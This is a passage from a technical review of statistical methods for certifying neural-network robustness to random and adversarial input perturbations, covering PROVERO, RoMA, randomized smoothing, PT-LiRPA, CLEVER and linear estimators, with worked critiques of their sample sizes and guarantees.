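The draws must be independent. Suppose a tester films 1,000 scenes and takes 100 nearly identical frames from each. If the network either succeeds on all the frames of a scene or fails on all of them, the 100,000 frames carry no more information than 1,000 independent draws. With no failures, the correct upper limit on p is about 0.3%, but treating the frames as independent would give 0.003%. A similar problem arises when a network's answer depends on earlier inputs, so Baluta and colleagues require that no run use results from another.

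The input model must also match the inputs the network receives in use. If 1% of real images show rain and the input model never produces rain, the network could fail on all of those images even if p is one in a billion. An imperfect input model can still support a weaker claim. For example, if every set of inputs is at most ten times as likely in use as under the input model, the failure rate in use is at most 10p. Without some such limit, even unlimited draws from the input model can't bound the failure rate in use.

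Developers have to finalize the network before anyone draws the samples. Suppose 20 candidate networks each have a failure probability p of one in a million, the limit that the test is meant to rule out. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million draws without a failure. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, and a developer who then releases that one will have a certificate that means little. Retraining a network on the failures found and testing it again on the same samples causes a similar problem. Drawing new samples for the final network solves both.

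Mistakes in the failure test limit how small a p one can measure. A test that wrongly reports a failure for one in 1,000 correct outputs will give an estimate near 0.001 even if p is one in a million. A test that misses half the failures will halve the estimate. For an image classifier, comparing the logits is exact as long as the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, but strong noise can make a digit illegible, so that the right answer is unclear. Such mistakes are harder to avoid when a program or another model evaluates free text.

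Certifying many inputs at once requires a correction. With 1,000 images and 95% confidence for each, up to 50 of the bounds can be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 hold, the tester can divide the allowed error probability γ by 1,000. This raises the number of failure-free draws per image from 3 million to ln(20,000) × 1 million, or about 9.9 million. Estimating only the average failure probability p over the dataset requires no correction. The tester can draw a new image with each perturbation, and about 18,400 draws estimate the average to within 0.01.

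### Deciding whether p is below a threshold

A manufacturer who has to show that p is below a limit doesn't need an accurate estimate of p. Baluta and colleagues' tool, PROVERO, takes a threshold θ, a tolerance η and a permitted error probability γ. It should return "yes" with probability at least 1 − γ if p is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if p is above θ + η. There is no guarantee for values in between. Baluta and colleagues state only one assumption, that the tester can draw independent samples.

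PROVERO saves draws by running easier tests first. Suppose θ is 0.1, η is 0.001 and the true p is 0.3. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes a very large sample, but a few thousand draws are enough to show that p is well above 0.101, so no finer test is needed. The tool starts with wide intervals on both sides of the threshold and repeatedly halves them, keeping the halves nearer the threshold, until a test gives an answer. Each test can err, so PROVERO divides γ by the largest number of tests it might run. The chance that at least one test errs is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so it stays within γ.

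For this example, with γ = 0.01, Baluta and colleagues report 4,246 draws, against more than 55 million for estimating p directly. Their formula for direct estimation overstates the number needed, since by Hoeffding's inequality 10.6 million draws give the same accuracy. That is still about 2,500 times as many as their method uses, because the true p is so far from the threshold.

The advantage is less clear in their experiments on 33 networks for handwritten digits. With θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, PROVERO needed 80,424 draws per image on average, which Baluta and colleagues describe as 687 times fewer than direct estimation. But by the binomial distribution, a simple test that draws a fixed 10,600 inputs and answers "yes" when at most 4 of them fail would also meet both guarantees. The tolerance η is also ten times the threshold θ, so a "yes" only supports the claim that p is at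 most 0.0011.

The method scaled to networks that verifiers of the time couldn't handle. On five ImageNet classifiers, PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 98% of cases within 2,000 seconds each, while ERAN, then a leading verifier, timed out on all five. On the digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the perturbation size exceeded 0.05. However, a "yes" from PROVERO allows some failures.

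Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO returns "yes" for a threshold of 0.001. Using 25 images per network, they compared this size with the smallest perturbation that each of two strong attacks needed. The average correlation was 0.858 for one attack and 0.844 for the other, but it was as low as 0.39 for individual networks. They suggest using the PROVERO perturbation size to compare networks without depending on any particular attack.

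The two sizes can be highly correlated and still differ greatly, as the linear classifier shows. If an image is a distance b from the boundary, an attacker needs a step of length b, and noise of level σ causes a failure with probability Φ(−b/σ). This probability equals 0.001 when σ is b/3.09, so the noise level that the classifier tolerates is exactly proportional to the attacker's step, and the two are perfectly correlated across images. But with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noise vector at that level is about 18 times as long as the attacker's step.

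### Fitting a normal curve to the network's confidence

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, is meant to estimate small failure probabilities from about 1,000 random perturbations of each input. For each perturbation, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class, rather than only whether the network fails. If these values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed any given level. In one example, the mean is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the values exceed it for roughly 4% of perturbations.

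Because of the threshold, RoMA measures something narrower than p. In the experiments, an error counted only if the network's confidence in the wrong class was above 60%, so a wrong answer given with 55% confidence didn't lower the score. Levy and Katz justify the threshold by saying that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low.

The values usually aren't normally distributed. They passed the Anderson-Darling test for normality for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each value v with (v^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln v if λ is 0, with λ set to make the result as close to normal as possible. It then repeats the test and reports failure if the values still don't pass. RoMA completed 82% of the queries in one experiment and 90.48% in another. Averages over the completed queries could overstate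 robustness if the images left out are less robust.

The normality test does not guarantee that RoMA's scores are sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. A sample can look normal where most of the values are and still reveal nothing about rare, extreme values, which is where RoMA relies most on the assumption of normality. Suppose one perturbation in 100,000 falls in a small region where the network is confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing that region. The sampled values may then fit a normal curve very well, and RoMA might estimate a failure probability of one in a billion when the true value is at least 10,000 times higher.

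The normality assumption was also unnecessary for some of the results. RoMA estimated the average probability of a confident error at 2.888% for cats and 0.610% for trucks. Each class has 1,000 test images, with 1,000 perturbations for each image, so counting the confident errors would have given precise averages without assuming normality or dropping any images.

*gRoMA* (2023) extends the method to whole classes by averaging RoMA scores over 100 images per class and bounding the error with Hoeffding's inequality. The class averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. But with 100 scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence allows an error of about 13.6 percentage points, far more than the differences between the classes. A tighter bound would require more images or a justified limit on how much the scores can vary.

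In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions, and that developers use RoMA or gRoMA to show that their systems comply. As evidence of accuracy, they cite a comparison on the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, where RoMA's results were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. If that 1% means one percentage point, the comparison can't show whether RoMA is accurate enough to check a limit of one in a million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption doesn't always hold, for example when characters in a language model's input are randomly substituted.

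### Measuring distances or average error instead

*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) combines verification with sampling. It starts from each image's critical ε, as in the robustness distributions above. The robustness margin at 5% is the perturbation size at which 95% of correctly classified images are still robust. Verification determines the critical ε for each tested image, and only the generalization from those images to all images is statistical.

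That step needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each image has a 5% chance of a critical ε below the true margin, so the number of such images in a sample is binomial. With 100 images sorted by critical ε, the 95% confidence interval runs from the second-smallest value to the eleventh-smallest. With only 20 images, there is a 36% chance that every critical ε is above the true margin, so even the smallest value is not a reliable lower bound.

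Kielhöfer and colleagues also tried assuming that the critical ε values follow a log-normal distribution. They compared three digit classifiers by repeatedly sampling from precomputed values. With the assumption, about 100 images were enough to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, compared with at least 200 without it. This reduces computation considerably when each image takes hours to verify. But the experiment covers only three small networks and a margin at 5%, where the data contain many values on both sides. An estimate of the margin at 0.01% would depend on the far tail of the fitted curve, and the risk would be much the same as with RoMA.

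In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure the size of the error instead of classing each output as a success or a failure. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a whole test set, compute the mean squared error of the outputs, and repeat this to find a level that the error stays below with 95% probability. This suits networks that predict a number, such as a mortality rate, where there may be no obvious point at which an error becomes a failure. For classifiers, they use a similar score that compares the predicted class probabilities with the right answer.

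They plot this error level, as a multiple of the error without noise, against the amount of noise in standard deviations of each input feature. When all numeric features were perturbed, the error level doubled at 0.15 standard deviations for a handwritten-digit classifier and at 0.30 for a breast cancer classifier. For a heart disease classifier, it had not quite doubled at 1.0.

Levene and Harris also rank their five datasets by the shape of these curves, after removing differences in height. The network for cancer deaths comes first, although its error doubles at a noise level of only 0.055, the lowest of the five. A user who cares about the size of the errors therefore needs to look at the curves themselves.

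An average over a test set can also hide rare failures. The digit classifier's score without noise was 0.0137 on 1,000 images. If noise made it completely wrong on one image it had classified perfectly, the score would rise by only 0.001, about as much as if its probabilities had become slightly less accurate on many images.

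## Measures and guarantees between the average and the worst case

A network's average error over many perturbations can hide rare, severe failures, and its maximum error reflects only the worst perturbation. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice and colleagues (2021) argue that it is also valuable to measure robustness on a sliding scale between the two. Robey and colleagues find the same problem in training. Networks trained against the worst perturbation of each image usually become less accurate on unperturbed images. Robey and colleagues suggest that this happens because such training treats all perturbations alike and overcompensates for rare ones. Training on randomly perturbed images reduces accuracy less but leaves networks vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes.

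### Giving large losses more weight

Both proposals start from a loss, a number that increases as the output gets worse. Suppose that, of ten equally likely perturbations of one image, six give a loss of 0.1, two give 0.2, one gives 1.0, and one gives 3.0. The table gives several summaries of these losses and shows how each would change if the largest loss were 30 instead of 3.

| Summary | Largest loss is 3 | Largest loss is 30 |
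|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Norm of order 2 | 1.01 | 9.49 |
| Norm of order 10 | 2.38 | 23.8 |
| Quantile that ignores the worst 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst 20% | 2.00 | 15.5 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 30.0 |

Rice and colleagues use the norm of order q,

(E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q),

where ℓ(δ) is the loss under perturbation δ and E is the average over random perturbations. Raising the losses to the power q gives the large ones more weight. At q = 1 the norm is the mean, and as q grows it approaches the maximum, or strictly the essential supremum defined earlier.

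If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the norm is p^(1/q), where p is the failure probability. An image that fails on one perturbation in a million adds 0.000001 to the sum over a dataset at q = 1, but 0.25 at q = 10 and 0.87 at q = 100. An image that always fails adds 1 for every q.

At large q, the norm depends almost entirely on rare perturbations that random draws may miss. Rice and colleagues therefore interpret it as a partition function, the total by which one divides a set of weights to make them add up to one. Here each perturbation's weight is its original probability times ℓ(δ)^q. They estimate this total by path sampling, which moves gradually from the original distribution to the weighted one. For positive losses, it can use the identity

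ln(norm of order q) = average over t from 0 to q of E_t[ln ℓ(δ)],

where E_t is the mean under the distribution weighted by ℓ(δ)^t. A Markov chain, a random walk that visits perturbations in proportion to their weights, supplies the samples for each t. Rice and colleagues report much better estimates than simple random sampling gives.

Robey and colleagues object that the norm is too hard to compute during training and that q has no clear meaning. In the example, a developer can't work out from a norm of 2.38 at q = 10 how many perturbations cause a failure. They object similarly to another compromise, a smooth approximation to the maximum, because its gradients become unstable when it is close to the true maximum.

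### Allowing a fraction of perturbations to fail

Robey and colleagues instead choose a tolerance ρ and require the network to be correct on all but a fraction ρ of perturbations. For a general loss, they replace the maximum with the smallest number u for which P(ℓ(δ) > u) ≤ ρ. In the example, ρ = 0.2 gives u = 0.2, because only two of the ten losses are larger. This quantile does not depend on the size of the losses above it, so it stays at 0.2 even if the largest rises to 30. It can also be lower than the mean, as it is here.

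This quantile is difficult to minimize in training, because it is neither smooth nor convex. Finance has the same difficulty with "value at risk", a quantile of possible losses, and often replaces it with conditional value-at-risk, the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ. Conditional value-at-risk is never below the quantile, and it equals

min over α of [α + E[max(ℓ(δ) − α, 0)]/ρ].

At α = 0.2, the two largest losses, 1 and 3, exceed α by 0.8 and 2.8. These excesses contribute 0.36 to the average over ten perturbations, and 0.2 + 0.36/0.2 = 2.0, which is the mean of the two losses.

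Robey and colleagues' training algorithm draws M random perturbations of each image and computes the loss on each one. It raises a threshold α if more than a fraction ρ of the losses exceed α, and lowers α if fewer do. It then adjusts the network to reduce the losses above α. Setting ρ = 1 gives the ordinary average loss, and smaller values concentrate training on the worst perturbations.

The number of draws limits how small a tolerance the algorithm can use. When ρM is 1 or less, choosing α to minimize the sample average gives the largest of the M losses, whatever ρ is. A tolerance of 0.0001 therefore has the same effect as any smaller one unless training draws more than 10,000 perturbations per image. The method also doesn't replace a defence against attackers, since the CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained this way classified only 0.71% of images correctly under attack.

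For a loss of 0 or 1, conditional value-at-risk is min(p/ρ, 1), where p is the fraction of perturbations that fail and ρ is the fraction tolerated. With ρ = 1%, an image with p = 0.5% meets the tolerance but still has a conditional value-at-risk of 0.5. Training on this measure therefore continues to reduce failures after an image meets the tolerance. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies a family of losses that includes min(p/ρ, 1). Losses in this family must change gradually with p, so the family excludes Robey and colleagues' original criterion, which jumps from 0 to 1 when p passes ρ.

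### How much a small tolerance helps

Robey and colleagues show in a simple model that even a tiny tolerance ρ can nearly eliminate the loss of accuracy. The model has two classes of points with Gaussian distributions around opposite centres, and the perturbations are uniform within a ball of radius ε. They compare the best linear classifier for a given ρ with the best possible classifier for unperturbed points. As the number of dimensions d grows, the gap in error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but it doesn't shrink when ρ = 0.

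Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. In a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the volume is about 0.04ε from the centre, and one that cuts off a millionth is about 0.09ε away. A classifier that may fail on one perturbation in a million can therefore have its boundary much closer to the input than one that must never fail. The looser requirement preserves accuracy, but it also allows an attacker to cause an error with less than a tenth of the permitted perturbation size.

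A tolerance can also reduce the number of training examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the summary from Robey and colleagues' paper that this number is the same as in ordinary learning, whereas worst-case learning can need arbitrarily many. The proposition behind this claim is narrower. For any constant ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there exists a set of candidate classifiers for which the required number of examples is

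- proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) when ρ = 0, and
- a constant, as in ordinary learning, when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

The proposition assumes a loss of 0 or 1 and a distribution of perturbations that has a density and covers the whole allowed region. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the set of classifiers depends on the tolerance. They prove that a favorable set exists for each ρ₀, but not that neural networks for classifying photographs form such a set. The advantage also grows slowly as ρ₀ falls, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million.

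### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing can convert class frequencies under random noise into a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain length. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often gives to copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

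Suppose f gives the top class to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, with p_A above one half. An attacker who adds δ to x moves the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. Nothing else is known about f, so the certificate has to allow for the classifier on which this shift does the most damage. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. For p_A to be the right share, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p_A. After the shift, the top class still has a share of at least

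Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

No perturbation shorter than R can change the prediction of g. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The formula is the best possible, since for any longer perturbation, the prediction of g changes for some f with the same p_A. In the linear example from the start of the report, the boundary was 0.5 away, σ was 0.1 and p_A was Φ(5), so R is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which equals the true distance.

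The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. Suppose the network f misclassifies everything in a ball of radius 0.01 beside a photograph and is correct everywhere else. Almost no noisy copies land in that ball, so p_A is very close to 1 and R is large, but an attacker can still make f fail with a tiny change to the photograph. A manufacturer who wants to rely on the certificate has to deploy g, which runs f many times for every prediction.

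Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to obtain a lower confidence bound on its share of them, and use this bound in place of p_A in the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. They allow a 0.1% chance that a stated radius is too large. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

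Prediction alone needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the procedure abstain often, even though the certificate is correct, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the top class's share close to one half.

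The best smoothed ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its accuracy without the radius requirement was 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the best classifier's figures were 12% and 44%. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

These radii measure the straight-line length of a perturbation. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. But an ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and a perturbation that changes all of them by a single level has a length of about 1.5.

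### The limit on the certified radius

If all n noisy copies get the same class, the zero-failure formula given earlier makes the lower confidence bound on p_A equal to γ^(1/n), where γ is the allowed error probability. The largest radius the procedure can certify is therefore

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(γ^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and γ = 0.001, the bound on p_A is about 0.99993 and R_max is about 3.8σ. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

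More samples raise the limit very slowly. Cohen and colleagues say that 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. Reaching 5σ takes 24 million unanimous samples, and reaching 6σ takes 7 billion. A method that measures rare failures more efficiently might raise the limit, but Cohen and colleagues chose not to use Webb and colleagues' method because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

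Increasing σ raises the largest certifiable radius in proportion, but heavier noise also destroys more of the image. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95. Cohen and colleagues used σ = 1.0 to obtain certificates at radius 3.0, which is why accuracy fell to 44%. They argue, however, that larger images can tolerate heavier noise before the content becomes unrecognizable.

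### Worst-case tests on a random sample of inputs

Whereas smoothing samples the noise around one input, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, sample inputs and run a worst-case test around each one. The test, which they call an oracle, returns the distance to the nearest failure. They also record the network's confidence in its prediction, because they expect confident predictions to be more robust.

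A sampled image is a counterexample to a pair (r, κ) if the network's confidence is at least κ but the nearest failure is closer than r. Blohm and colleagues draw enough images that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the sample contains a counterexample to every pair for which counterexamples have a probability of at least β. If the sample contains none for some pair, it follows that

P(distance to failure < r, given confidence ≥ κ) < β/p_min,

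provided that at least a share p_min of all inputs has confidence κ or higher. They estimate from the same sample which values of κ meet this condition. A new input with confidence κ then gets a probable lower bound on its distance to failure, namely the smallest distance among sampled images with at least that confidence.

With β = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 images and limits the share of exceptions to 1%. With β = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, it needs 31,635 images and limits the share to 5%. The number of images doesn't depend on the size of the network or the input, because the argument uses only two numbers per image. If the tester fixed a single pair (r, κ) in advance, about 53,000 images without a counterexample would be enough for β = 0.0001, with the same share of the error probability. The larger sample makes the guarantee hold for all pairs at once,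 so the tester can choose the pair after seeing the results.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the oracle. For networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues used a verifier based on linear bounds. It proves a lower bound on each distance, so the guarantee applies to true robustness. For a network with 9.5 million parameters, they used an attack. An attack may miss the nearest failure, so the guarantee limits only how often the same attack would succeed within r. The slowest set of tests on this larger network took about five hours per run.

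Sampling from the wrong distribution can make the result worthless. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the distribution sampled and the real one, the limit on exceptions becomes

(β + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

With the stricter settings above, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in total, so a sample of 989,534 contains many noisy versions of the same photographs.

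Blohm and colleagues checked the bounds against test images in 230 runs on 40 networks, and the results were consistent with the guarantee in 211. The other 8% of runs appeared to violate it, well above the 1% error probability they had allowed, although some of these may be due to chance in the test images. They attribute most of the violations to differences between particular validation sets and the real distribution. The violations were small, with exceptions making up at most 1.7% of sufficiently confident test images, compared with the permitted 1%.

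### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari and colleagues, replaces a verifier's computed ranges for the hidden units with sampled ranges. It runs random inputs from the allowed region through the network, records the smallest and largest value at each unit, and computes the linear bounds from those narrower ranges.

Sampled ranges can be too narrow, so Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees. The weaker one covers a fraction F of the region. The chance that more than 1 − F of the region gives a unit a value below the smallest value in n samples is F^n, so about 4,600 samples are enough for F = 0.999 and 99% confidence. Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to both ends of a range together, but an exact calculation for both ends gives about 6,600 samples.

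This guarantee adds little to ordinary sampling. If 4,600 random inputs cause no failure, that shows with 99% confidence, without any linear bounds, that the network is correct on 99.9% of the region. The remaining 0.1% may contain adversarial examples, and the theorem does not limit how far the unit values there fall outside the sampled range.

The stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole region. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. PT-LiRPA extends each end of a unit's sampled range by a margin based on the gap between the two most extreme values at that end and on how the other values become sparser near it. The tester divides the allowed error probability among all the ranges so that they are all correct together with, for example, 99% confidence.

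Linear bounds gave a lower limit of −42 on the small network used earlier to illustrate them, too low to prove that the output stays above −35. With sampled ranges and the added margins, Marzari and colleagues obtain −34.91, just high enough to support the claim without splitting the problem into cases.

However, the stronger guarantee assumes that unit values near the minimum and maximum follow a particular mathematical form. This holds only in the limit of very large samples and under conditions on the network, and a sample of any fixed size can miss a narrow region with extreme values. When Marzari and colleagues applied the method directly to the small network's output, the margin was too small, and the upper limit of 18.83 fell slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. They argue that adding linear bounds makes such errors less harmful because those bounds are usually too wide. Combining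 the two methods gave an upper limit of 24.3.

On seven networks for digits and small photographs, with ten images each, PT-LiRPA certified perturbation sizes that were on average 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those from CROWN, an earlier method, used alone. The advantage was smaller when sampling was combined with tighter bounds. A larger certified size is an improvement only if the certificate is correct. The only comparison with exact results that is reported in full covers one image on a digit network, where the PT-LiRPA ranges contained the exact range for all ten outputs.

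Marzari and colleagues also report certified sizes up to 2.26 times those from randomized smoothing, although smoothing certified a larger size on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Smoothing certifies a different classifier, so these figures don't show which method better describes the original network.

### Estimating the distance to the nearest failure

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER in 2018 to estimate how far an attacker has to move an input before the network fails. It relies on the fact that if the original class leads by 1.5 and the lead can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, the nearest failure is at least 1.5/3 = 0.5 away. The steepest rate of change near the input is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by measuring the gradient at random points and applying extreme value theory.

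If CLEVER's samples miss a small region where the rate of change is 30, the true bound is 0.05 instead of the estimated 0.5. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A security guarantee needs a distance within which no attack can succeed, and CLEVER can overestimate that distance.

He demonstrated this by rounding each input value to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. Rounding barely changes the predictions, so a vulnerable network remains vulnerable. But the rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point, and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. Attacks that follow the gradient can fail for the same reason, a problem called gradient masking.

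CLEVER is intended only for functions whose rate of change is bounded, which excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, 1,000 random images with 3,072 values each have about a 0.3% chance of touching any ramp. He added that rounding to finite precision creates similar steps in any network on a digital computer, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this affects the result.

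*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the flat gradients that occur when output probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. The paper adds that CLEVER samples many perturbed images, so some are likely to fall outside any small area where the gradient is misleading. It treats layers with jumps, such as Goodfellow's rounding step, as a remaining problem that requires extending the method. However, logits don't help when units in earlier layers are saturated, and wider sampling doesn't guarantee that any sample reaches the steepest region. A high CLEVER score can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the samples missed the places where it isn't.

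## Whether the estimate can be computed without thousands of samples

A Monte Carlo estimate requires running the network many times per image, about 10,000 times for the small image classifiers that Han and colleagues tested. The two-class linear classifier needed no sampling. Its boundary was five standard deviations of noise away, so the failure probability p was Φ(−5). Han and colleagues extend this formula to many classes, then apply it to ordinary networks by treating them as linear near the input.

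### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Write c for the predicted class and g_i(x) = z_c(x) − z_i(x) for its lead over rival class i. In a linear classifier, noise δ changes this lead by u_i·δ, where u_i is the difference between the two classes' weights. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each input value, u_i·δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖u_i‖. The boundary with class i is therefore

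t_i = g_i(x)/(σ‖u_i‖)

standard deviations away, and the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−t_i).

The prediction survives if the noise crosses none of the boundaries. Simply adding up the crossing probabilities would count noise that crosses two boundaries twice. The exact answer is

1 − p = P(r₁ < t₁, r₂ < t₂, …),

with one standard Gaussian variable r_i for each rival class. The correlation between r_i and r_j is the cosine of the angle between u_i and u_j. This joint probability is called the multivariate normal distribution function.

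Suppose there are three classes and both boundaries are two standard deviations away. If the boundaries coincide, the average-case robustness is Φ(2), or 0.977. If they are at right angles, the crossings are independent, so the robustness is 0.977², or 0.955. Real cases often lie in between, because both boundaries involve the same predicted class. For example, if the weight vectors of the three classes have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the correlation is 0.5 and the robustness is 0.959.

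The overlap matters more when there are more classes. With nine rival classes, each with its boundary two standard deviations away, the robustness is 0.977 if the boundaries coincide but 0.81 if the crossings are independent. With 99 rival classes, as in CIFAR-100, the robustness under independence falls to 0.10. Han and colleagues found strong correlations between the boundaries in practice, so assuming independence would give a poor estimate.

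The multivariate function generally has no simple formula, and software evaluates it by sampling. This saves computation mainly because the samples don't require running the network. Han and colleagues argue that it is efficient because it needs only one dimension per rival class, which is nine for CIFAR-10 instead of the input's 3,072. But they also note that the accuracy of a Monte Carlo estimate doesn't depend on the dimension.

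The formula also holds approximately for many other kinds of noise. If each input value changes independently, u_i·δ is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The approximation fails when a few pixels dominate the sum. It is least reliable for boundaries many standard deviations away, because the theorem gives little guarantee of accuracy in the far tails.

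### Two linear approximations of a network

The Taylor estimator replaces the network with its tangent at the input. It uses the actual lead g_i(x) and sets u_i to the gradient of g_i, so it requires no noisy samples of the input.

Even gentle curvature can make the tangent misleading, because a noise vector with thousands of dimensions is long. In the earlier example, with 3,072 input values, σ = 0.1, a gradient of length 1 and a lead of 0.5, suppose that noise also lowers the lead by 0.01‖δ‖². The squared length of the noise is close to 30.7 on almost every draw, so this term removes about 0.31 of the lead. That leaves 0.19, or 1.9 standard deviations, and p is about 2.7%. The Taylor estimate is still 2.9 × 10^−7, because the gradient of the extra term is zero at the input.

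The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator uses the linear function that best fits the network over the whole cloud of noisy inputs. The function's value at the centre of the cloud is the average lead over those inputs, and its slope is the average gradient. In the example, the average lead is 0.19 and the average gradient still has length 1, so with enough samples the MMSE estimate is almost exact.

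The MMSE estimate works well here because the curvature is the same in every direction. Suppose instead that the lead falls by 10(v·δ)², where v is a single unit vector perpendicular to the gradient. This term removes 0.1 of the lead on average, which leaves 0.4, so the MMSE estimate of p is Φ(−4), about 0.003%. The true value is about 3%, because the term removes the entire lead whenever the noise moves the input by more than about 0.22 along v, in either direction. More samples would not correct this error, because even the best linear fit describes the network poorly.

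### Accuracy and running time

Han and colleagues tested the estimators on linear models and small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and on ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared the results with Monte Carlo estimates that used 10,000 draws per image. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the MMSE estimator came closest to the Monte Carlo estimates, followed by the Taylor estimator, and both were more accurate when the noise level σ was small. On linear models, both were accurate at every noise level.

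They also trained ResNet-18 networks with a penalty on the length of the gradient, which makes a network more robust and more nearly linear. The MMSE estimator stayed accurate over a wider range of noise on these networks. But the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 94% to 85%, so developers may not want to use the networks that are easiest to assess this way.

The reference estimates use 10,000 draws, so a failure probability below one in 10,000 usually produces no failures. The tests therefore can't show whether an analytic estimate of one in a million is right, although the formula readily produces such numbers.

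Han and colleagues report that the MMSE estimator converges with about 5 noisy samples, compared with 10,000 for Monte Carlo. That may be true of averages over many images, but it is doubtful for a single image. Even in an exactly linear network, averaging the lead over N samples gives t_i a standard error of 1/√N, which is 0.45 for N = 5. If a boundary is two standard deviations away, the estimated distance would typically fall between 1.55 and 2.45, so the estimate of p would range from 6.1% to 0.7%, while the true value is 2.3%. For the same network, the Taylor estimator would be exact. Han and colleagues used 500 samples in their accuracy tests, which reduces the standard error to 0.045.

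The table shows their running times in seconds for 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18. In the last column, the graphics processor handled many noisy inputs at once.

| Estimator | Samples per image | CPU, one at a time | GPU, one at a time | GPU, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 6,071 | 1,196 | 35 |
| Taylor | none | 8 | 2 | under 1 |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 | 6 | 2 |
| MMSE | 100 | 837 | 102 | 6 |

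In the text of the latest version, Han and colleagues report speed-ups of 35 times for the Taylor estimator and 17 times for the MMSE estimator. The accompanying table gives only figures for samples processed one at a time, which imply speed-ups of about 760 and 150 times on a CPU and about 600 and 200 times on a GPU. The reported speed-ups match the appendix's figures for batched samples, which are the fairer comparison because anyone drawing 10,000 samples would process them in batches.

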